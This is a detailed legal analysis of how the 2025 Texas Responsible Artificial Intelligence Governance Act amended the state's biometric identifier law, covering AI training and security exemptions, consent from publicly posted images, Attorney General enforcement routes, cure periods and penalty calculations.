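# How the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act changed the state's biometric privacy law

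## The Texas biometric law and how the Attorney General enforces it

Biometric privacy laws govern physical data that a machine can use to recognise a person, such as a fingerprint, a voice pattern or the proportions of a face. Texas has one of the oldest such laws in the United States, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI), which is section 503.001 of the state's Business and Commerce Code. It requires companies to notify people and obtain their consent before collecting such data for commercial purposes. In 2025 the state legislature amended CUBI through House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149, or TRAIGA), which also created separate rules on artificial intelligence. The amendments and the new rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

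The law firm Perkins Coie dates CUBI to 2001, seven years before Illinois's better-known biometric privacy statute, though the present section took effect in April 2009. Only the state Attorney General can sue under CUBI, and for two decades none did so publicly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Texas Attorney General's Office Zeroes In on Data Privacy* (2024), Ken Paxton brought the first case in February 2022, against Meta over Facebook's photo-tagging, and a second against Google that October. Both companies settled, Meta for $1.4 billion, so neither case produced a final ruling on the statute's vaguer terms.

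### What CUBI requires

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 503. Biometric Identifiers* limits the term "biometric identifier" to a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "record of hand or face geometry". The last item matters most for AI because face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a faceprint, which it can compare with the numbers for other faces. A faceprint is very probably a record of face geometry and therefore covered by the definition, although an ordinary photograph is not.

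A company must inform individuals and get their consent before capturing their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. The statute does not prescribe a form for the notice or the consent, so a written release is not strictly necessary. In *Texas Enforcement of Biometric Law Focuses on Artificial Intelligence*, the Holland & Knight lawyers Huffman and Treas (2022) nevertheless advise against burying consent in a longer agreement.

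Further duties attach to whoever possesses the identifier afterwards. The holder may not sell, lease or disclose it except in four situations:

- the individual has consented to disclosure for identification in the event of disappearance or death;
- the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the individual requested or authorised;
- another statute requires or permits the disclosure (the state's public information law does not count);
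- the disclosure is by or to a law enforcement agency, for a law enforcement purpose and in response to a warrant.

That list does not include general consent to a sale, so a customer's agreement does not make it lawful for a company to sell their faceprint to an advertiser.

The holder must also protect the identifier with reasonable care, and at least as well as it protects its other confidential information. It must destroy the identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than one year after the purpose for collecting it expires. If another law requires the holder to keep a document connected with the identifier for longer, the one-year limit starts when that requirement ends. For identifiers that an employer collects for security, the purpose is presumed to expire when the employment ends.

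Before 2026, CUBI exempted only voiceprint data that financial institutions retain, as the older text in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 503.001* shows. The maximum penalty was $25,000 per violation, as it is now.

The law does not define "capture" or "commercial purpose." In *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers*, the law firm Frost Brown Todd recommends treating any business purpose as commercial, to be safe. Paxton's office took a similarly broad view in its petitions against Facebook and Google. Huffman and Treas read those petitions to mean that improving an AI model may itself be a commercial purpose, and that passing identifiers between affiliated companies is a disclosure. The petitions also covered people who did not use the companies' products, and did not allege that the companies could identify each face by name. These are a litigant's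 positions, and a court might reject any of them.

People cannot sue under CUBI when a company captures their face or voice data. The Texas Attorney General's public overview of the law, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, describes the office's enforcement authority as exclusive. A change of Attorney General can therefore change how much the law matters in practice. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November 2026 election and will succeed Paxton, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026).

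### HB 149 and the order of questions

The Texas House approved HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April 2025. The Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17 a week later. The enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, records these votes. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives the bill's aim as protecting safety, rights and privacy while encouraging safe advances in AI.

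The bill made four changes to CUBI. Under the public-image rule, subsection (b-1), a picture of someone online does not by itself count as notice or consent unless that person made it public. The training exemption, subsection (e)(2), exempts building and offering AI from CUBI unless someone uses a system to uniquely identify a specific individual. The security exemption, subsection (e)(3), exempts AI that a company develops or deploys against fraud, security incidents and other illegal activity. The reuse rule, subsection (f), applies CUBI's possession and destruction duties, and its penalties, when a company later uses training data for a commercial purpose that is not exempt.

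A lawyer who wants to know whether the amended law covers a particular use of faces or voices can take the questions in this order:

1. Has someone captured a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose?
2. Is the use exempt?
3. Did the individual receive notice and give consent before the capture?
4. If not, what is the penalty, and by which route can the Attorney General seek it?

Exemption is considered first because no part of section 503.001 applies to an exempt activity, so a company with a valid exemption does not need to argue about what people consented to.

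### The second enforcement route

Besides amending CUBI, HB 149 added a new Chapter 552 to the same code. Most of the chapter concerns other matters, such as AI systems designed to encourage self-harm. But section 552.054(c) states, "A violation of Section 503.001 is a violation of this section." Taken literally, this provision makes every breach of CUBI a breach of Chapter 552 as well, whether or not the company used any AI.

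The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* sets out a separate procedure, which starts when a consumer files a complaint through the Attorney General's website. The Attorney General can then issue a civil investigative demand, a written order for documents and answers before any lawsuit. The demand can cover an AI system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. A "consumer" here is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context. CUBI protects an employee who objects to a fingerprint time clock at work, but that employee does not seem to be a consumer who can start this procedure.

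HB 149 gave the Attorney General until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint mechanism online. By June 2026 the office was already directing complaints about AI systems to its online Privacy complaint form, on its page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. The page does not mention Chapter 552, but the chapter requires only an online means of complaining, and the form appears to be enough. The deadline also depended on funding. Section 9 of HB 149 excuses a state agency from a mandatory duty in any year for which it has no specific appropriation, and the Texas Legislature's fiscal note records that the bill appropriated nothing. A separate provision, which Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026) reproduces, requires the Attorney General to set up a web page for AI complaints.

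If the Attorney General concludes that someone has violated the chapter, the office must send written notice naming the provisions at issue and then wait 60 days before suing. It cannot sue if, within that time, the recipient cures the violation and provides a written statement saying so, with supporting documents and any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat.

Defendants sued under Chapter 552 have protections that CUBI lacks. There is a rebuttable presumption that they used reasonable care. They are not liable if another person put their AI system to the prohibited use, or if they discovered the violation themselves through feedback, adversarial testing or certain internal reviews. The state cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. However, the Attorney General can recover legal fees and investigative costs. If the Attorney General recommends it, a licensing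 agency can also suspend a violator's licence or add a penalty of up to $100,000.

Section 552.054(a) defines "biometric data" to include a voiceprint, but excludes any data generated from a photograph, a video or an audio recording. Software normally computes faceprints from images and voiceprints from recordings, so the exclusion removes most of what one would expect the term to cover. The effect is limited because the definition matters only in subsection (b), which restricts government. Subsection (c) refers to violations of CUBI, which has its own definition without the exclusion.

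Subsection (b) bars governmental entities from developing or deploying AI that uniquely identifies a person, using biometric data or images gathered from public sources, without that person's consent. The ban applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has under constitutional, state or federal law. Public universities and hospital districts are exempt.

The law firm Alston & Bird takes subsection (c) to mean only that a governmental agency that violates CUBI also violates the new act. The subsection's placement directly after a rule for government gives that reading some support, but its wording does not. Unlike subsection (b), subsection (c) does not name governmental entities, and CUBI regulates capture for a commercial purpose, which is not what agencies usually do. The more natural reading is Frost Brown Todd's, which treats companies as subject to both laws.

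### Can the Attorney General skip the cure period?

CUBI does not require the Attorney General to give notice before suing, and it gives defendants no right to cure. An Attorney General who wants to sue quickly might therefore bring claims only under CUBI (section 503.001) and not under Chapter 552.

The argument for letting the Attorney General sue under CUBI without first offering the 60-day cure period is fairly simple. CUBI authorises the Attorney General to sue for its penalty, and HB 149 left that subsection unchanged. The 60-day rule is in a different chapter and applies when someone is found to have violated "this chapter". The same act can violate both statutes, and nothing in HB 149 makes its remedy exclusive. If the legislature had wanted to give biometric defendants a right to cure, after more than twenty years without one, it could have added it to CUBI.

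A defendant would answer that every CUBI violation is now also a Chapter 552 violation, so an Attorney General who has found the first has necessarily found the second and must send the notice. Until the 60 days are over, the Attorney General "may not bring an action against the person", and the text does not limit that bar to actions under Chapter 552. The legislature wrote such limits elsewhere. The chapter's defences apply in "an action under this section", and the notice rule in the state's general privacy act, which Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154* reproduces, refers to "an action under Section 541.155". The defendant could add that if the two statutes truly conflict, the later one prevails under the Texas Legislature's *Code Construction Act*, which sets general rules for reading the state's codes.

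The comparison with neighbouring provisions is a good point, but the argument goes too far. Read literally, the sentence would stop the Attorney General from suing the company over anything for 60 days, even an unpaid debt. Some limit has to come from context, and the obvious one is "an action under this chapter". The later statute would prevail in a plain conflict, but there isn't one, because a court can give effect to both statutes by applying each procedure to its own penalty. The Attorney General probably has the stronger argument, though a defendant could still file a serious motion to dismiss.

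If Alston & Bird is right about subsection (c), the dispute would not matter for private companies, because they could not invoke a cure period and would not face Chapter 552's penalties.

The Attorney General can also use a third statute, the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which is the state's general consumer protection law. It allows the office to issue investigative demands and take sworn testimony before suing, and it carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026). Paxton pleaded it alongside CUBI against Meta in 2022. It was also the basis of the suits against Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord that Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes. The DTPA fits best where a company has misled people about what it does with their data.

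### What 10,000 faceprints could cost

Suppose a company computes faceprints of 10,000 Texans for a commercial purpose, without notice or consent, and no exemption applies. If each faceprint counts as one violation, the company's potential liability is as follows.

| Route | Penalty per violation | Total for 10,000 faceprints |
|---|---|---|
| CUBI | up to $25,000 | up to $250 million |
| Chapter 552, curable but not cured | $10,000 to $12,000 | $100 million to $120 million |
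| Chapter 552, uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 | $800 million to $2 billion |

CUBI sets a maximum penalty but no minimum, so a court could award far less than $250 million. Chapter 552 sets minimum penalties and adds $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continued violation.

Much therefore depends on whether a court considers the violation curable, a word that HB 149 does not define. The company could delete the faceprints and change its practices, but it could not go back and obtain consent before the capture, as CUBI requires. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a capture without consent is never curable. The choice of statute also depends on this question. For a curable violation, CUBI allows the larger maximum penalty and, if the Attorney General is right about the cure period, a suit without waiting. Chapter 552 allows a penalty up to eight times as large as CUBI's if the violation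 is uncurable.

The example assumes one violation per faceprint. Huffman and Treas report that in the Facebook case the Attorney General argued that capturing an identifier unlawfully and then keeping it are two violations. On that view, the CUBI maximum in the example doubles to $500 million.

### Conduct before 2026

HB 149 has an effective date but no transition clause for CUBI, so the general rules of the Code Construction Act decide which text governs older conduct. A statute is presumed to apply only to future conduct unless the legislature expressly makes it retrospective. Ezel's *TX GA-0780* summarises a 2010 Attorney General opinion that resolves doubts against retroactivity. An amendment also leaves earlier violations and penalties in place, and the state may still investigate and sue over them as if the statute had not been amended. The one exception is that if an amendment reduces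 a penalty that no court has yet imposed, the lower penalty applies.

The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. GA-0418* (2006) applied that exception to people who sell homes by instalment and fail to send buyers an annual statement. The legislature had cut the penalty for some of these sellers from $250 a day to $100 per missed statement, without a transition clause. Abbott, then Attorney General, concluded that the old law determined whether a seller had committed a violation and the new law determined the amount of the penalty. Such opinions are persuasive but not binding in Texas courts, as the commentary in Ezel's *TX AG Opinion GA-0418* notes.

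The same method gives a fairly clear answer for CUBI. The old text decides whether a capture in 2024, for example, was unlawful, and the penalty is still up to $25,000 because HB 149 did not change that figure. It seems that a company could not use the new exemptions to "reduce" its penalty to zero, because an exemption changes what counts as a violation, and under the reasoning of the 2006 opinion, the old law decides that. Chapter 552's penalties are new and do not apply to earlier conduct.

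The law is harder to apply to data that a company captured before 2026 and still holds. The old text still governs the capture, but the amended text governs keeping the data after 1 January 2026, because that is later conduct. A company could therefore owe a penalty for taking a faceprint in 2024 but have an exemption for storing it in 2026. If it has no exemption for storage, the Attorney General's theory that unlawful possession is a separate violation could expose it to an additional penalty and gives the state a way to apply Chapter 552 to the old data.

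## When building or using an AI system is exempt

HB 149's exemptions are for artificial intelligence. The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, defines this broadly as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Modern face and voice recognition software qualifies because it predicts whether one picture or recording matches another. An older fingerprint reader that compares two prints by a fixed formula may not qualify, because it arguably doesn't infer anything.

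CUBI's duties apply whether or not a product uses AI. The definition of AI matters mainly for the exemptions, so a broad definition reduces regulation under CUBI instead of increasing it, as it usually would. A company will therefore normally want its product to count as AI.

### The training exemption

Subsection (e)(2) exempts the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers when it is part of work to develop, train, evaluate, disseminate or otherwise offer an AI model or system. The exemption does not apply if someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

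The list of exempt activities leaves out capture, which CUBI forbids without notice and consent. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can capture people's faceprints for training without asking them.

The wording gives good reason to think that developers must still get consent to capture biometric identifiers. The public-image rule, which the same bill added, refers to "capture or storage", so the drafters treated the two as different and could have put both in the exemption. Even if the exemption does not cover capture, it would still help developers by freeing them from the one-year destruction deadline and the limits on disclosure, which are awkward for a training set that a company keeps for years and shares with contractors. The reuse rule also fits this reading. It covers identifiers "captured for the purpose of training" and restores the duties on possession and destruction,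 but does not mention consent, a requirement that would not need restoring if the exemption had never removed it.

On the other side, subsection (e) begins "This section does not apply to", and the consent requirement is part of that section. Software captures a faceprint by processing a picture, so capture and processing are often the same step. The reuse rule can also support this side, since it assumes that developers capture identifiers for training and does not make consent a condition. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) and Alston & Bird both describe an exemption from the consent requirements, but their summaries are brief and make no argument about the missing word.

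The exemption probably covers a developer that computes faceprints from pictures it already holds, because that is processing in the ordinary sense of the word. The argument for exemption is weaker when a developer scans people's fingerprints for a training set, because capture is then a separate first step and the developer can ask those people for consent. A developer that wrongly relies on the exemption risks a penalty for every person in the data.

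It is also unclear whether the exemption covers companies that only use AI. A shop that buys a camera system to estimate its customers' ages is not developing AI, and it is not obviously "offering" it either. Perkins Coie's *Texas Enacts Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes the exemption as covering both development and deployment of systems that do not identify people, which would include the shop. But (e)(2) does not list deployment among the exempt activities, while the security exemption directly below it does. The shop's best argument is that deploying a system to identify people ends the exemption, so deploying it for another purpose presumably does not.

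### What counts as identifying someone

CUBI does not define "uniquely identifying a specific individual". The words suggest picking out one person from everyone else. Because the test is the purpose of the use, a system that could identify people but that nobody uses in that way should remain exempt. Four common uses show where the line might fall:

- Searching a crowd for people on a list is identification on any reading.
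- Verifying one person, as when a phone compares its user's face with the owner's, is very probably identification. The system answers only yes or no, but the question is whether this is one particular person.
- Grouping unnamed faces, as when a photo app collects all the pictures of the same stranger, could go either way.
- Estimating age is not identification, because thousands of people share the same answer.

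When software only groups faces, a company would argue that nobody has been identified until a name or something else links the group to a real person. The Attorney General would probably answer that "uniquely" means distinguishing one person from all others, which the software has already done. That would fit the office's earlier petitions, which did not depend on the companies being able to name every face. The company's argument is much weaker once users can add a name to the group.

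### When a customer uses the system to identify people

The exemption ends when "a system is used or deployed" for identification, and the text does not specify by whom. If a developer sells a model that finds faces so that a camera can focus on them, and one customer adapts it to recognise visitors, the developer loses the exemption under a literal reading.

Chapter 552 gives developers a defence when other people misuse their systems, but only in an action under that chapter, so the Attorney General can avoid it by suing under CUBI. The legislature may have left the defence out of CUBI deliberately, since it wrote one into Chapter 552. But it would be odd to excuse a developer under one statute and fine it under the other for the same act by a customer.

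A court would probably look at the developer's own role in how the system was used. A developer that advertises its model for recognising people, or knows that customers buy it for that, should expect to lose the exemption. One that forbids identification in its contracts, and cuts off a customer who ignores the ban, has a good argument for keeping the exemption, though the law's text does not guarantee it.

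### The security exemption

Subsection (e)(3) exempts the "development or deployment" of AI for three groups of purposes. The first is preventing, detecting or responding to illegal activity of any kind, security incidents, fraud, identity theft, harassment, and malicious or deceptive conduct. The second is preserving a system's integrity or security. The third is investigating, reporting or prosecuting whoever is responsible for acts in the first group. Any business can rely on the exemption, which does not require the crime to be serious or the system to be accurate.

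Only the training exemption in (e)(2) excludes the identification of individuals, although Mondaq's *Texas Passes TRAIGA* describes the exemption in (e)(3) as excluding it too. That condition would make little sense in (e)(3), since an investigator usually needs to find out who did something.

The security exemption applies to every requirement in section 503.001. A shop that uses face recognition to catch thieves therefore appears to be exempt from the notice and consent requirements, the ban on selling faceprints, the duty to protect them and the deadline for destroying them. But the exemption could be read more narrowly. The training exemption expressly covers the "storage" of identifiers, while the security exemption covers only developing or deploying a system. A shop must store a watchlist to use it, but selling the list to an advertiser, or keeping it after switching the system off,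 is hard to describe as deployment.

CUBI's existing rule for employers, subsection (c-2) of the Texas Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, supports the same conclusion. It presumes that an employer's security purpose ends when the employment ends, and HB 149 left it in place. If (e)(3) exempts AI-based door locks from every duty, the rule applies only to employers with older equipment, and a court might hesitate to narrow it that much.

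The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell security and anti-fraud products, welcomed the exemption. Its *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) argues that it had been unclear whether security counted as a "commercial purpose", and that requiring consent was unworkable for such products. The association says some suppliers withheld products or features from Texas customers as a result, but it does not name the suppliers or count the products. One county asked the Attorney General whether its school district's vendor could provide particular security features. The association's point about consent is strong, because a shop cannot expect a thief to agree to be recognised.

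The strongest privacy objection is that, even granting that point, the exemption goes much further than it needs to. To find one thief, a camera has to compute a faceprint for everyone who walks in. The difficulty of getting consent does not justify letting the shop store those faceprints carelessly, keep them forever or sell them. The legislature could have lifted the consent requirement for security and kept the other duties. Most of the people affected have done nothing wrong, and they cannot change their faces after a data breach. They may never learn that the shop has their faceprints, and they cannot sue.

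The association replies in part that the exemption brings CUBI into line with the state's general privacy act, which has a similar one. That makes the law more consistent, but it also means the general act may not cover what CUBI exempts. In Colorado, by contrast, companies need employees' consent even for access control, although they can sometimes make consent a condition of the job, according to Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy* (2025). They must also delete biometric data within 24 months of the last interaction, or sooner if they no longer need it.

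### The reuse rule

Subsection (f) applies if someone captured an identifier to train an AI system and it is later used for a commercial purpose that subsection (e) does not describe. Because subsection (e) describes security, a company could train a photo editor on a set of faceprints and then pass them to its fraud department without triggering subsection (f).

When the rule does apply, it restores CUBI's limits on sale and disclosure, the duty of care and the deadline for destruction. A company could already have missed that deadline by the time it applies again. Suppose a company finishes training in March 2026, plans no further training, and starts using the faceprints for advertising in September 2027. Its purpose for collecting them expired in March 2026, so the one-year limit ran out in March 2027, six months before the duty to destroy them returned.

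Commentators disagree about whether the notice and consent requirements also apply again. The Security Industry Association says they do, and Biometric Update reports that the full scope of CUBI applies again. Frost Brown Todd describes the later use as "governed by CUBI", which seems to mean the same. But subsection (f) mentions only possession, destruction and penalties, and the House committee's bill analysis ties the penalties to violations of "those provisions", meaning the ones on possession and destruction. Notice and consent must also come before capture, so a company cannot obtain them in time for faceprints it took years ago.

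The narrower reading is therefore better, but it protects companies less than it seems to. If the new use computes faceprints from new pictures, each faceprint is a new capture that needs its own notice and consent. And if the training exemption never covered capture, the company should have obtained consent at the start.

### How the wording changed in 2025

The exemption began in a separate bill, HB 3755. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who also wrote HB 149, introduced it on 4 March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Texas bill proposes regulation of biometric identifiers in AI applications*. The text of HB 3755 (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 3755*, 2025) matches that of a Senate bill, SB 2490 (Texas Legislature, *Relating to biometric identifiers used in the performance of artificial intelligence*). BillTrack50's *TX HB3755* (2025) shows that the House bill went to committee on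 26 March and died on 2 June.

The introduced version of *H.B. No. 149*, which Capriglione filed on 14 March, included a biometric rule that covered only government systems and expressly excluded commercial ones. The House committee's replacement text, *C.S.H.B. No. 149*, added an exemption based on HB 3755. The Senate committee rewrote that exemption in *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), which it approved by 11 votes to 0. The Senate committee's wording of the exemptions is now law.

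| | HB 3755 and SB 2490 | House committee | Senate committee (now law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exemption covers | AI itself, and related training, processing or storage | Training, processing or storage involved in AI systems | The same activities, if involved in developing or offering AI |
| Exemption ends if | The activity's purpose is to identify someone | The activity's purpose is to identify someone | Someone uses or deploys a system to identify someone |
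| Security exemption | None | None | Included |
| Reuse rule applies to | "Another and separate" commercial purpose | Any later commercial purpose | A later commercial purpose that is not exempt |
| Definition of AI | Machine learning and related technologies | Machine learning and related technology | Any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs |

The bill's history helps to explain why the exemption lacks the word "capture". HB 3755 also omitted the word, but did not need it because it exempted "artificial intelligence" as a whole. The House committee dropped that phrase and kept the rest of the list. The omission may therefore be an editing accident, a reading that favours developers, or a deliberate narrowing. At least one group did not think the House version clearly protected data gathering. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149*, which opposed the bill on free-market grounds,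 warned that the public-image rule might prevent common training practices. It asked for an exception for datasets used only for research, testing or development before release. The Senate committee then added "developing, training, evaluating" to the exemption, but not "capture".

The change to what ends the exemption seems more deliberate. Under the House text, a developer could rely on its own innocent reason for processing the data. Under the Senate text, the exemption depends on what happens to the system afterwards, which strengthens the argument that a customer's use can count against the developer. The Senate committee also replaced "involved in artificial intelligence systems" with a list of activities of developers and suppliers, which supports the view that a business that only uses AI must rely on the security exemption.

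The new limit on the reuse rule fixed a problem in the House text, under which a company that trained a model for sale might have triggered the rule just by selling it.

The reason for the security exemption is harder to establish. The exemption was not in the bill when the Senate committee held its hearing on 1 May. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for that day includes Clearview AI, which sells face search to police; TechNet, a technology trade group; the Texas Association of Business; and Texas Appleseed, an advocacy group. All four testified "on" the bill, meaning neither for nor against it, and no witness is listed as against it. The list does not record what they said, so it is not evidence that any of them asked for the exemption. The Texas Senate Research Center summarised the new text on 20 May without giving a reason for the exemption. TCJL, a group that speaks for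 business defendants, noted the exemption but thought the relief for insurers and banks was the most significant change.

### Four examples

CUBI does not apply to a company that trains a photo-editing model on pictures of faces if its software never records the geometry of a face, because a photograph is not a biometric identifier. If the software measures each face so that the model can learn to retouch it, the company is probably exempt, because it is processing identifiers to develop AI and nobody is using the model to identify people. A court could still find that the exemption does not cover capturing identifiers. If the company later added a feature that finds every picture of the same person, the exemption would be in doubt.

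A second company trains a voice-cloning model, which computes a numerical description of a speaker's voice, probably a voiceprint, and generates new speech from it. The training exemption probably applies because the system's purpose is to imitate a voice, not to identify the speaker, even though listeners may recognise them. The company might also check that each customer is uploading their own voice. This check does identify people, but the company can rely on the security exemption because the purpose is to prevent impersonation.

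Suppose a shop uses face recognition to compare everyone who enters with a watchlist of known shoplifters. This use is exempt, even though its purpose is to identify people. The shop's marketing team then uses the same system to recognise people on the list and exclude them from special offers, and later to recognise regular customers and send them advertisements. The reuse rule does not apply, because the shop did not capture the faceprints to train AI, but CUBI applies directly because these marketing uses have no exemption. The shop must therefore give notice and get consent for each new faceprint it takes for marketing. It could point out that (e)(3) does not require security to be the only purpose, whereas other parts of HB 149 refer to a "sole intent". A court would probably reject that argument, because it would let any business exempt its marketing by adding a list of thieves. The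 shop has a better argument about the faceprints it took earlier, because CUBI's possession duties may not cover them if security was not a "commercial purpose".

In a final example, a developer captures faceprints to train a photo editor and later sells them to a face-search company. If that company lets the public look up strangers, the reuse rule applies to the sale. None of CUBI's four exceptions permits the sale, so it is unlawful even if everyone in the data agreed to it, and the developer faces CUBI's penalties. If the buyer instead searches faces only for fraud investigators, the developer could argue that the reuse rule never applied because it sold the data for developing a security system, a purpose that subsection (e) describes. The Attorney General would reply that selling data is neither developing nor deploying AI. If the developer is right, the sale's legality depends on who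 the buyer's customers are.

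## When a picture or recording found online counts as consent

A company without an exemption must notify people and get their consent, and it may argue that people consented by appearing in pictures online. Under the public-image rule, subsection (b-1), that argument mostly fails, but there is an exception for a picture that "was made publicly available by the individual" it shows. The main uncertainty is whether that exception makes every public selfie count as consent.

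An exempt company does not have to consider whether a picture or recording found online counts as consent. The Security Industry Association makes this point about security uses such as investigating fraud. A developer that scrapes faces (collects them automatically from websites) to train a photo editor may also be exempt, but it is uncertain whether the training exemption covers capture. A face-search website that lets anyone look up a stranger does have to consider consent, because the training exemption does not cover identifying people and looking up a neighbour out of curiosity is not a security purpose.

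### What the wording covers

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* applies the rule "for purposes of Subsection (b)", the part of CUBI on notice and consent, so the rule does not affect CUBI's other duties. Even if a public selfie counts as consent to a faceprint, the company must still protect the faceprint, destroy it on time and not sell it.

The words "based solely on" limit the rule to cases where the picture is the company's only evidence of consent. If the person also accepted a clear notice about face recognition, the company can rely on that, no matter who posted the picture. A social network's general terms are weaker evidence because they may not mention unrelated companies that scrape the site.

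The rule refers to "capture or storage," but subsection (b) requires consent only for capture. The Attorney General might argue that companies now need consent for storage too. But the rule only describes what does not count as consent under subsection (b), which would be a strange place to create a new duty. More probably, the phrase stops a company from defending a database of faceprints by pointing out that the pictures used to make it are public.

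The phrase "Internet or other publicly available source" extends the rule to newspapers, broadcasts and public archives. The word "other" implies that the drafters thought of the internet as public, although much of it is behind passwords. Whether the rule covers private pages makes little practical difference, because even if it doesn't, the company must still show that it gave notice and got consent, and a picture on a private page is not evidence of either.

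The rule also refers to images "containing" biometric identifiers, which probably loosely describes pictures from which software can compute a faceprint. The wording could support an argument that a photograph is itself an identifier, but HB 149 did not change the definition of that term, which still requires a "record" of face geometry.

### Does posting your own picture amount to consent?

On a broad reading of the exception, people who post their own pictures publicly have received notice and given consent, so any company may compute faceprints from those pictures. On a narrow reading, the exception only means that notice and consent are not automatically ruled out. The company may argue that the posting showed consent, but the Attorney General can respond that nobody told the person about the capture beforehand.

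Alston & Bird takes the broad reading most clearly, describing the amendment as an exemption from notice and consent for identifiers that people make public themselves. Frost Brown Todd leans the same way, saying that an online image is not consent unless the individual "personally uploaded" it. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* and Biometric Update use similar wording. None of the four gives an argument for this reading. WilmerHale's *Texas Enacts New AI Law* (2025) and the legal blog Inside Privacy's *Texas Enacts AI Consumer Protection Law* stay close to the statute's negative wording, which fits either reading. None of these commentators defends the narrow reading, so the case for it has to come from the statute's text.

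There is quite a good case that uploading a picture of yourself is not in itself consent. Subsection (b) requires the company to inform the individual before capturing an identifier, and someone who uploads a holiday selfie has been told nothing by a face-search company, which may not have existed at the time. An exception to a rule about what is not consent also does not establish what is. A theatre that admits nobody without a ticket may still turn away a ticket holder who arrives late. When the legislature wanted to lift CUBI's duties altogether, it used much plainer words in subsection (e), "This section does not apply to".

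The narrow reading leaves the exception with very little effect. The words "based solely on" already let a company rely on evidence beyond the picture. If posting your own picture never amounts to notice, the exception changes nothing, and courts try to avoid reading a clause as pointless. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the exception allows a court to infer consent from an unusual posting, such as a portrait that someone uploads to a public collection for testing face recognition. The legislature seems unlikely to have added the exception just for that.

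The bill's history gives the broad reading some further support. The Texas Legislature first considered a rule that covered only government and had no exception. The House version applied the rule to companies but also had no exception, as the Texas Senate Research Center recorded on 30 April 2025. The Senate committee added the exception, and the House accepted it. The senators presumably expected it to change the outcome of some cases, but the Texas Senate Research Center's later summary only repeats the new words without explaining them.

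On the broad reading, someone who posted one selfie in 2012 would have consented to its use by every company that ever finds it, for any commercial purpose, because HB 149 does not limit the exception to pictures posted after it took effect. Biometric Update's *The biometric law of the jungle* reports that Clearview AI, the face-search company, made a similar argument in an Illinois lawsuit. In Clearview's view, it did not matter if someone who posted an anniversary picture on a family blog had no idea what might follow. On the broad reading, Texas law accepts that argument for the spouse who posted the picture, but a company without an exemption would still need the other spouse's consent.

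A court would probably adopt the broad reading, mainly because it gives the exception a purpose. But the text does not require that reading, and a company that relies on it risks penalties under CUBI. The legislature has had no regular session since it passed the bill. In *Privacy Legislation in Texas*, Huffman, Treas and Fleischaker (2026) therefore expected the Attorney General to be the main source of privacy policy in 2026. The legislature could settle the question when it meets in 2027.

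Neither the rule nor its exception directly governs faceprints that a company captured before 2026. The Attorney General and companies may still cite them in disputes over those faceprints, because WilmerHale and others describe the amendment as clarifying the law. The Attorney General could argue that a picture's presence online never counted as consent, and a company could argue that people who posted their own pictures had consented even before the amendment.

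### Eight cases

The following results would apply to a face-search website, or a similar service for voices, that has no exemption and never contacted the people whose faces or voices it captures.

| What the company found | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A selfie that the person posted publicly | Consent | Probably no consent |
| A group photo that a friend posted publicly | Consent only from the friend, if the friend is in it | No consent from the others, and probably none from the friend |
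| A press photograph | No consent | No consent |
| A selfie that only the person's friends can see | No consent | No consent |
| A private picture that someone leaked | No consent | No consent |
| A podcast guest's voice, which the host uploaded | Probably no consent | Probably no consent |
| A public selfie that someone else copied to another site | Probably consent | Probably no consent |
| A public selfie that the person later deleted | Consent if the capture came first, otherwise uncertain | Probably no consent |

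The readings lead to different results only when the person shown made the picture public, regardless of who took it. A professional portrait can be consent if the sitter puts it on a public page, but a leaked selfie is not. A child's picture posted by a parent is not consent either, nor is a staff portrait that an employer puts on its website, because neither the parent nor the employer is "the individual" shown.

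The press photograph is a harder case if the person pictured sent it to the newspaper for publication. Frost Brown Todd's phrase "personally uploaded" would exclude it, but the statute's wording is broad enough to cover someone who makes a picture public through another person. The company's argument for consent would be strongest for a celebrity whose publicist posts pictures on the celebrity's instructions.

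The statute does not define when a person has made an image "publicly available", so Perkins Coie considers the rule's limits unclear. A post is probably public if anyone can see it after opening a free account. A post visible only to 3,000 approved followers probably isn't, because the person chose who could see it, although a court might disagree if the person approved everyone who asked.

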